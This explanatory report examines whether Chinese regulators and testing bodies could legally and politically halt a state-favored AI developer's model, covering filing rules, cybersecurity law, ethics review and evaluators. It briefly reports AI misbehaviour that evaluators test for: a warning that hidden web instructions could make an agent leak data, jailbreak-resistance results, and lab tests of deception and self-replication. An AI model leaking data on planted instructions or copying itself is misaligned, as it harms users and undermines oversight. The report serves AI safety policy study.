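# Could a Chinese State Evaluator Halt a Favored Domestic AI Developer?

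## How China governs AI, and why a halt would matter

Several proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safer rely on the same mechanism. An outside evaluator tests a developer's most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches a danger threshold that governments or companies set beforehand, the developer has to halt. A halt is a binding order to stop. Depending on the proposal, it can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, running it as a public service or transferring it abroad.

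These proposals are mostly written with American companies in mind. But Chinese developers are now close behind the American ones, and the Chinese state wants several of them to succeed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Whether a Chinese evaluator could stop a company the state favors depends on how power works in China.

### The Party, the cabinet and the regulators

China is a party-state. The Chinese Communist Party sets policy through the Politburo Standing Committee, a group of seven led by Xi Jinping, and through party commissions for fields such as cyberspace, national security and science. The State Council, China's cabinet, and its ministries turn that policy into rules, budgets and inspections.

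No Chinese agency is independent of the Party in the way a Western central bank or court may be independent of its government. The US Federal Reserve can raise interest rates over the president's objections, and a European court can strike down a minister's order. In China, the central bank is part of the State Council, Party committees supervise the courts, and a regulator's authority lasts as long as the leadership backs it.

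The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for AI, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. It polices online content and data, and companies must register public generative AI services with it before launch. The CAC sits under a Party commission. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs that commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to the officials who handle AI in Beijing and Washington. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and also writes its technical standards. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, but in sensitive cases the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, can bypass it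 and intervene.

These bodies answer to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the commission above the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees science and technology policy, and another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, supervises industry and has influence over MIIT. Asia Society describes the fragmentation as deliberate, saying Xi has balanced his senior colleagues against each other and kept AI out of any single chain of command. An order to halt a favored developer's model would affect all of these portfolios, so Xi could easily have to settle a dispute over it himself.

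The balance of power between the agencies shifts with the leadership's priorities. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in print, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described the episode in a July 2025 paper and noted that Chinese officials measure influence partly by the order of signatures. The NDRC had gained influence because the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind.

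China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council put one on its work plan in 2023, and the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on it. For now, the CAC and other agencies regulate AI through narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services.

### The developers and how far behind they are

Six companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, a start-up with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, surprised the world, and apparently its own government, with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI and also based in Beijing, makes GLM. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes models under its own name. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. All six are private companies with varying amounts of state backing.

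Many of these companies' models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model on their own machines. Companies have sound commercial reasons to release models this way. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and within three days it was so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model on their own hardware, so it can reach many more users than Moonshot's servers could support.

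Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so an order to stop a release has to arrive before the weights are published. That can leave little time. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, so an evaluator who first saw the model at its unveiling would have had ten days to act.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American developer Anthropic had reached its score 93 days earlier with Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it has grown only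 because no better open model has appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is toward the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the smaller numbers deserve a little suspicion. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. His open-weight category excludes Chinese models that stay on their developers' servers.

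Still, all of these estimates are in months, and a Chinese developer has caught up with a leading American model before. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. If an American model crosses some danger threshold, a downloadable Chinese model of similar general ability may be only about three to six months away. It might not be equally dangerous, because a combined index is a poor measure of any one skill, such as designing a pathogen.

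### A halt that an outside test sets off

The clearest version of the proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggested treating the most advanced models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control (the AI acting outside effective human direction), and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the government judged the risks unacceptable based on the results, it could block or reverse the model's release.

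In this scheme, the evaluator reports its finding and the government orders any halt. The computing threshold determines only which developers are tested. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei also asks for protection against political favoritism, which would be hardest to provide in a country where the government favors a particular developer.

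In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later called on developers to give outside teams the kind of continuous access employees have, so that those teams can check safety commitments, examine the training process and report incidents. He specified that "pacing" does not mean halting training. The Toda Peace Institute would go further, with an international body that would work alongside the United Nations and have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

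Setting a threshold in advance takes some of the pressure off the people who would have to halt a model. They are under the most pressure to approve it when it is ready to ship, because by then a lot of money and prestige depend on its release. But the threshold helps only if whoever can override it chooses not to, and in China the leadership can override any agency.

### Why other countries ask about China

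A company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company slowed its internal development in 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Countries worry about the same thing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Even Amodei (2026), who wants to slow down, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His plan does include coordination with China, and his September essay said any such attempt must take seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

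Much of the American argument rests on a guess about what Beijing would do, and the public signals from China sound discouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong reported in early December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). An analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American firms (The News International, 2026, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that American calls to slow down and American calls to race both aim to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Whatever the newspaper's motives, the point has some basis, since Amodei wants both to slow the frontier and to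 keep chip export controls. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) takes a similar view from the American side in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

All of this concerns slowing a whole industry under foreign pressure. Stopping one dangerous model at home for domestic reasons is a much smaller step, and a government that refused to slow its industry could still take it. Gao himself allowed for this when he said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

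After Xi and President Trump met in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. By early December the status of both was unclear. If the dialogue ever produces a mutual commitment to halt models above some threshold, each side will want to know whether the other can keep it.

### Three questions in one

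Whether China could halt DeepSeek is really three questions with different answers: whether the evaluator is allowed to order a halt, whether the state can impose one, and whether China's leaders would choose to.

The United States shows that a state can interfere with a leading domestic developer's flagship product if its leaders want to, even when its evaluator has no power to order anything. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no control over releases, and companies submit their models to it voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could get around its safeguards. The Straits Times'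 *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) describes the government abruptly withdrawing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

China has a similar gap between expertise and authority. Asia Society finds that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk because the institutes that know how to test models mostly have no authority to give orders, and the agencies with that authority lack the specialists. A Chinese model could still be stopped, since an institute's report could reach a regulator or a Party commission with the power to act. In both countries, an evaluator's influence also depends on more than its formal standing. In April 2026, for example, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job over his earlier work at Anthropic.

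The Chinese state's power over companies doesn't by itself show that it could or would halt an AI developer. Beijing stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following year, so it surely has the means to frighten an AI company. But whether it can impose a particular halt depends on what officials can see, and a training run is much less visible than a stock market listing. It also depends on whether the model's weights are already public. Even with complete control over a company, China's leaders may not want to halt its work.

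The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, with the leadership loosening rules to encourage growth when it feels technologically weak and tightening control when it feels strong. If that is right, the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot could make Beijing more willing to restrain them, contrary to what many Americans assume. But confidence in the country's technology and economic growth used to rise and fall together, and Carnegie found that they diverged in 2025, when the AI companies looked strong while the wider economy was weak. That didn't happen in the earlier cycles, so they are weak evidence of how the leadership would respond to a dangerous model from a company it is counting on.

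## What a halt could mean and which Chinese rules reach it

If China's leaders decided to restrain a developer, they would have to choose which activity to stop. A halt to training ends the computing run that produces a model. A halt to internal use bars a company's staff and software from running a model it has already built. A halt to release keeps a new model from the public, and a halt to a running service shuts down one that people already use. A halt to transfer abroad keeps the model's weights, or the know-how behind them, in China.

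Chinese law is strong on some of these and has almost no provisions on others, because regulators wrote most of it for products that reach the Chinese public. The two most important texts are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued jointly with six other agencies, and the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), which dates from 2016 and took its current form in January 2026.

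| Halt | Main legal instrument | Who holds the power | What backs it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics review of research projects | The developer's own committee or an outside review center | Review must come before the project starts | Weak; a state halt would need an order from above |
| Internal use | Cybersecurity Law, if the model endangers a network | Provincial or national authorities | Summons for executives, fines | Weak; a firm halt would need an order from above |
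| Public release | Interim Measures (assessment and filing) | CAC and its local offices | No launch without a filing; takedowns and fines | Clear |
| Running service | Interim Measures and Cybersecurity Law | CAC and other regulators | Suspension, closure, loss of license, fines | Clear, mainly for prohibited content |
| Transfer abroad | Technology export controls | MOFCOM | Refusal of an export license | Clear for technology under control, doubtful for free weights |

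### Services that reach the public

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, explains that the agencies added the exemption after public comments on an April draft. It lightened the burden on developers at the research stage and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI for everyday office work. The exemption also covers a powerful model that a lab uses only internally, though such a model has little to do with either purpose.

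Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules never define that phrase, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including access through a programming interface. Once a service is running, Article 19 lets regulators inspect it. The company must explain its training data and algorithms and give the inspectors technical help, which would help anyone investigating a dangerous model.

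Article 21 lets regulators order a company to suspend a running service. If another law already covers the violation, regulators apply that law's penalties. Otherwise they can warn the company, criticize it or give it a deadline to fix the problem. They can order the suspension if the company refuses to fix the problem or if the circumstances are serious. The agencies deleted the April draft's fines and its power to terminate a service, according to PwC's briefing *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023).

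Regulators need a violation before they can punish anyone, and the Interim Measures don't explicitly mention dangerous capabilities. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and it forbids harming others' physical or mental health. An official who wanted to suspend a chatbot because it could help design a pathogen would have to bring the case under one of those prohibitions. That probably wouldn't be hard, because the terms are broad and Party-supervised courts are unlikely to narrow them.

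Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law sets heavier penalties. If a company ignores an order to stop transmitting prohibited information and the consequences are exceptionally severe, regulators fine it between RMB 2 million and RMB 10 million and order it to suspend business, close its website or app, or give up its license. A big developer would worry much more about losing its app than about the fine, which is at most about $1.4 million. Alibaba paid a fine roughly two thousand times that maximum in 2021.

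### How a filing works

A filing starts with the developer testing its own model against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax.

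The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as pornography and incitement to subversion, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Another five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine and finance.

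To test for these risks, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. Human testers try at least 1,000 of the questions on the model, and the developer separately checks at least 1,000 with keyword filters or classification software. The model passes if at least 90 percent of its answers are clean on each check.

Testers also check what the model refuses, drawing at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

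This is mostly a test of content. Its list of risks includes none of the four dangers in Amodei's proposal, such as help with biological weapons. A question about explosives might come up under terrorism, but the test would record only whether the answer was acceptable. A model that could explain how to build a weapon but refused would pass that question. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. The standard also requires developers to audit their code and check models for hidden backdoors.

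The company then submits its paperwork online. According to Pi and colleagues, this includes the business license, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, a security self-assessment and a description of the product. For a large model, the company adds its rules for data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company then goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office, a stage for which the researchers found no explicit legal basis.

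If the CAC approves, the company receives a filing number. Approval can be slow, as developers found in 2023, but launching without it is risky. In July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps linked to ChatGPT because they lacked the required licenses, according to another Han Kun note, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). After launch, the company must report any change to the information it filed within ten working days of the change.

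Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese register with Britain's, using each country's official rules, guidance and published entries. By November 2025 the Chinese register contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations, and about 87 percent of the algorithms were generative AI. Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23) and Baidu (19), while 76 percent of the organizations had only one. Britain's register had about 80 records of tools that public bodies use, and those bodies face no formal consequences for failing to register a tool.

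The researchers conclude that China's register works as a form of pre-market approval. They did not try to measure how effective it is, and they are unsure whether officials can fully verify what companies submit. Some local governments also have a reason to want filings to succeed. Shenzhen, for example, offers subsidies of up to RMB 1 million for each registered algorithm.

DeepSeek had only two entries. The first appeared in June 2024, before the company released V3 or R1, the models that made it famous. This suggests that a developer doesn't necessarily need a new filing for each more powerful model. The standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but the developer does this assessment itself.

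### Ethics review before training

Ethics review is the closest thing to an approval requirement for AI work that hasn't reached the public. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, reports that certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the measures single out, among other things, systems that fuse humans with machines and significantly affect people's behavior, mental state or health.

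On paper, this ethics review could stop a training run before it starts, which the Interim Measures can't do. But the committee belongs to the developer, or the company can hire an outside service center instead. The same center can't also carry out the expert review of a high-risk project. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* says this turns ethics from a compliance threshold into a capability that companies can outsource. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the system, while MIIT and other agencies supervise it. MIIT is also responsible for promoting the industry.

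The system is also very new. MIIT launched a pilot in May 2026, starting in regions that already host national AI pilot zones. *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the pilot. A committee that mainly looks for those risks could easily approve a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

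### New clauses, agent guidelines and a missing law

The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, in Article 20. The state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The clause is in a chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China notes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. A regulator could cite it to justify scrutinizing a model more closely, but it does not authorize the regulator to stop one.

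In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These provisions are closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in the filing test. Still, the guidelines rely on developers and users to stop an agent. Separate guidelines on AI emergencies also leave this step to companies, listing service suspension as a way for them to contain an incident.

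Detailed tests for agents are further off. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China. In June 2026, the State Council also called for rules on AI testing.

A comprehensive AI law could fill the gaps, but it is unclear whether or when China will pass one. Caixin Global (2025) described the law as stalled and saw the new cybersecurity clause as part of a shift toward a more flexible framework. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one saying that conditions were "not ripe". The Straits Times reported that in August a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

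Scholars have written three draft AI laws, none of which has official force. The first was the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote another, and a group at Nanjing University released the latest in April 2026. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 each, and it leaves most of the detail to later regulations. It would prohibit some uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. According to AI Safety in China's summary, it would also treat an activity as high-risk if it has capabilities, such as automated decision-making or social mobilization, that might trigger systemic risk. That category could perhaps cover a dangerous model, but its examples are about how AI affects society, and regulators would still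 have to write the thresholds.

### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer uses a model only to write code and run experiments, and a test shows that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The Interim Measures don't apply, because the developer hasn't offered the model to the public. The developer's ethics committee may have approved the project months before the test.

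That leaves the Cybersecurity Law, whose definitions seem broad enough to cover a company's private computing cluster. A "network" is any system of computers and related equipment that handles information according to certain rules, and its owner is a "network operator". Under Article 58, provincial or national authorities who find that a network poses significant security risks can summon the company's head, and the company must then fix the problem as they require, which could include no longer running the model.

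This route suits some dangers better than others because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable, protecting them from attack, misuse and accidents, and keeping data intact and secret. That definition covers a model that breaks into other systems, but not one that can design pathogens but sits on a well-guarded server. The penalties for neglecting basic security duties are also modest, since Article 61 provides for warnings and fines but no suspension of business. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary of the amendment, puts the maximum fine at RMB 2 million, or about $286,000, for companies that don't operate critical infrastructure.

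Officials would also have to know about the model before they could halt it. Inspections under the Interim Measures cover public services, and the Measures don't require a company to report a model it keeps private. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies protect national security, so those agencies could probably get access if they had a reason to ask. The developer's staff would probably find the danger before officials did.

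A firm halt to internal use, or to a training run already under way, would therefore need an order from a higher authority. Article 60 allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular region if the State Council approves. That might cut a data center off from the internet, but the model could keep running inside it. The CAC or a Party commission seems more likely to simply tell the company to stop.

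The company might well obey without asking which law applied. Developers already go through local CAC testing that has no explicit legal basis. The comparison is imperfect because a company in the middle of a filing badly wants something from the CAC, while a company with a private model may not. But the large developers all run public services too, and the CAC can make trouble for those.

### Open weights on a foreign site

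If the developer uploads the same model's weights to Hugging Face, a foreign site where developers share models, the Interim Measures may not apply, because they cover services to the mainland public and a file on a foreign server isn't obviously one. A group of Chinese experts argued in *Science* in 2025 that the country's rules exempt both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, as AI Safety in China reported. Their reading deserves some weight because the group included lead drafters of two of the model AI laws, though it also included Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, whose employers benefit from the exemption. The group also acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones.

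Three other provisions give little power to impose a halt. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC arrange technical measures against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. The CAC could use this power to block Chinese users from a foreign site that hosts a model, but users elsewhere could still download the model. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires a security assessment before operators of critical infrastructure send personal information or important data out of China, and model weights don't clearly count as either. Article 29 bans supplying tools made specifically for cyberattacks, which might cover a model tuned for hacking but probably not a general-purpose one.

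Export control is the better fit, and MOFCOM issued new controls in 2026. To use them here, the ministry would have to treat a free upload as an export and show that its controls cover the model. It would also have to act before the upload, perhaps within days of first seeing the model. After the upload, regulators could still suspend the developer's chatbot in China, which would punish the company but leave every downloaded copy working. If an official learned of the danger in time, phoning the company and telling it to wait would probably be more effective than any of these articles.

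## The bodies that test AI models and how much authority they have

An official can tell a developer to wait only if someone has found the danger and reported it. Seven Chinese organizations could plausibly help with this, but only the CAC among them can give a company orders. The others can publish a result, write a standard or alert someone more powerful.

| Body | Answers to | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | What it tests | Can it order a halt? |
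|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Party cyberspace commission | State | Yes, when a company files a public service | Mostly content | Yes, to release or a running service |
| TC260 | National standards administration, with CAC guidance | State | None | Nothing, but it writes tests | No |
| CNCERT | Works with the CAC | State | None known | Software flaws and attacks | No |
| CAICT | MIIT | State | Only what companies submit | Hallucinations, coding models, agents | No |
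| CnAISDA | Unclear | Unclear | None | Nothing | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government backers | State support and commercial work | Its own models; no known right to others' | Cyberattacks, deception, self-replication | No |
| Concordia AI | Independent | Clients, including DeepSeek | Only what a developer grants | Misuse and loss of control | No |

### The CAC and the bodies around it

The CAC routinely reviews models through the filing process before the public can use them. A company that wants to launch a model must take part, and the CAC doesn't depend on the company for money.

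But filing mostly tests content and doesn't cover models that companies keep private. Chinese rules also don't require developers of the most advanced models to do regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the system relies mainly on researchers behaving ethically and telling the government about problems in time. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding highlighted her remark in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI.

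CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, specializes in cybersecurity and could supply some of the technical knowledge the CAC lacks. In March 2026 it warned the public that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly in China, leak data. It then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. All of this was nonbinding advice on running the software more safely.

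TC260 doesn't test models, but its standards determine what other organizations test. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. His deputies come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry) and a state center that evaluates the security of information technology. Concordia AI has since joined the group.

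This group could become important. If the filing standard gained a test of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the CAC could cite a failed test to refuse a filing, which would halt a release without any new law. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating risks from the most advanced models. But TC260's priorities for 2026 are broader topics such as agent safety, guardrails and data security, and none is specifically a test of dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which helped draft the current standard, would also have reason to resist a test that their own models might fail.

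### CAICT and the companies it tests

CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, has the longest public record of testing among the official bodies. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which persuades companies to take part. When ChinAI compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025, Ding judged CAICT's the clear standout for regular updates and partly credited the alliance.

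The first round, in 2024, tested how well models resisted prompts meant to get around their safeguards. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two models from DeepSeek. Testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They checked for errors, such as faulty or invented code, and for whether the models would help with malware.

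CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of their attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced attacks on their safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

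These poor results came from a Chinese government institute, but no rule required a company to withdraw a model graded "high risk."

CAICT published the full results on November 24, 2025, alongside a 58-page report on AI safety. The report also described a joint test with Ant Group, Alibaba's affiliate. The test found sensitive material in 6 percent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produced before answering. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, gave harmful answers three times as often when testers tried to induce them.

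CAICT withholds the models' names in most of its published results and gives no reason. One likely explanation is that companies take part voluntarily and would stop if the results embarrassed them. MIIT, which wants these companies to sell their models at home and abroad, would hardly welcome the bad publicity either. Without the names, customers and journalists can't put much pressure on a company whose model did badly. But CAICT knows which model is which, so it could tell MIIT or the CAC privately.

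The same report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Severe dangers that are already likely in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control to a future AI with general human-level abilities was rated only "medium-low", because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. The report left out chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed those dangers in public.

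In February 2026 CAICT widened its stated scope by releasing a second version of its benchmark that also covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But its first published results of the year were about AI agents that run on personal devices. Those agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

For the main 2026 round, companies registered their products for tests in June and July, and CAICT was then to publicize the results and award certificates. The announced tests included safety tests for coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building models. AI Safety in China noted that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

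A company that registers for testing can get a certificate to show its customers, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to register. Voluntary testing is a sensible way to raise ordinary standards, but it is poorly suited to catching a dangerous model whose developer wants to hide the danger. CAICT, like anyone else, can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but only after their release.

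CAICT is also under MIIT, so to get a favored developer halted, it would first have to persuade a ministry whose job is to make the AI industry grow. It would also be acting against companies it works with through the alliance, which has led voluntary industry commitments on agent safety. But companies would let a tester they distrusted see even fewer of their models. AI Safety in China, in its coverage of the new measures, reported that CAICT has said it will explore setting up a center for the ethics reviews that must now precede AI projects. The center may let CAICT look at projects earlier, but developers would choose whether to use it.

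### CnAISDA and Shanghai AI Laboratory

CnAISDA doesn't test models, although its founders present it abroad as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it is a coalition of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several of which run their own tests.

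The network's leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact tie to the state is unclear. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues think the loose structure suits the Party because it lets the Party avoid choosing one institution over its rivals or imposing binding safety requirements that might slow Chinese developers.

CnAISDA has well-connected people. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. He has also said that if humanity does nothing, it will "be eliminated" by AI. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues see signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the group may be influencing the leadership's thinking. In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main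 AI gathering, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the event. If Yao or Xue believed a model was dangerous, they could probably get the leadership to listen, but they would still need someone else to test the model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a strong candidate for that job. It trains the InternLM family of large models and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from that year's World AI Conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, calls it perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models. Triolo argues that serious evaluation requires access to a model's internals and to the versions saved during training, and that laboratories that build such models learn things an outside tester can't.

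In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI also published a risk management framework that sets out how to respond to test results. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A model in the red zone has crossed an intolerable threshold, and the framework calls for suspending its development, its deployment or both. This Chinese threshold is close to the one in Amodei's proposal. In the first round of tests under the framework, every model fell into the green or yellow zone.

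The laboratory's later tests were more demanding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. To assess the last of these risks, the researchers studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. They also tested whether models could copy themselves when resources were scarce.

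None of this binds another developer. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory, which makes InternLM, also competes with the companies it would judge. If its bad report stopped DeepSeek from releasing a model, DeepSeek could easily complain to Beijing that a competitor had blocked it.

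### Concordia AI and the DeepSeek test

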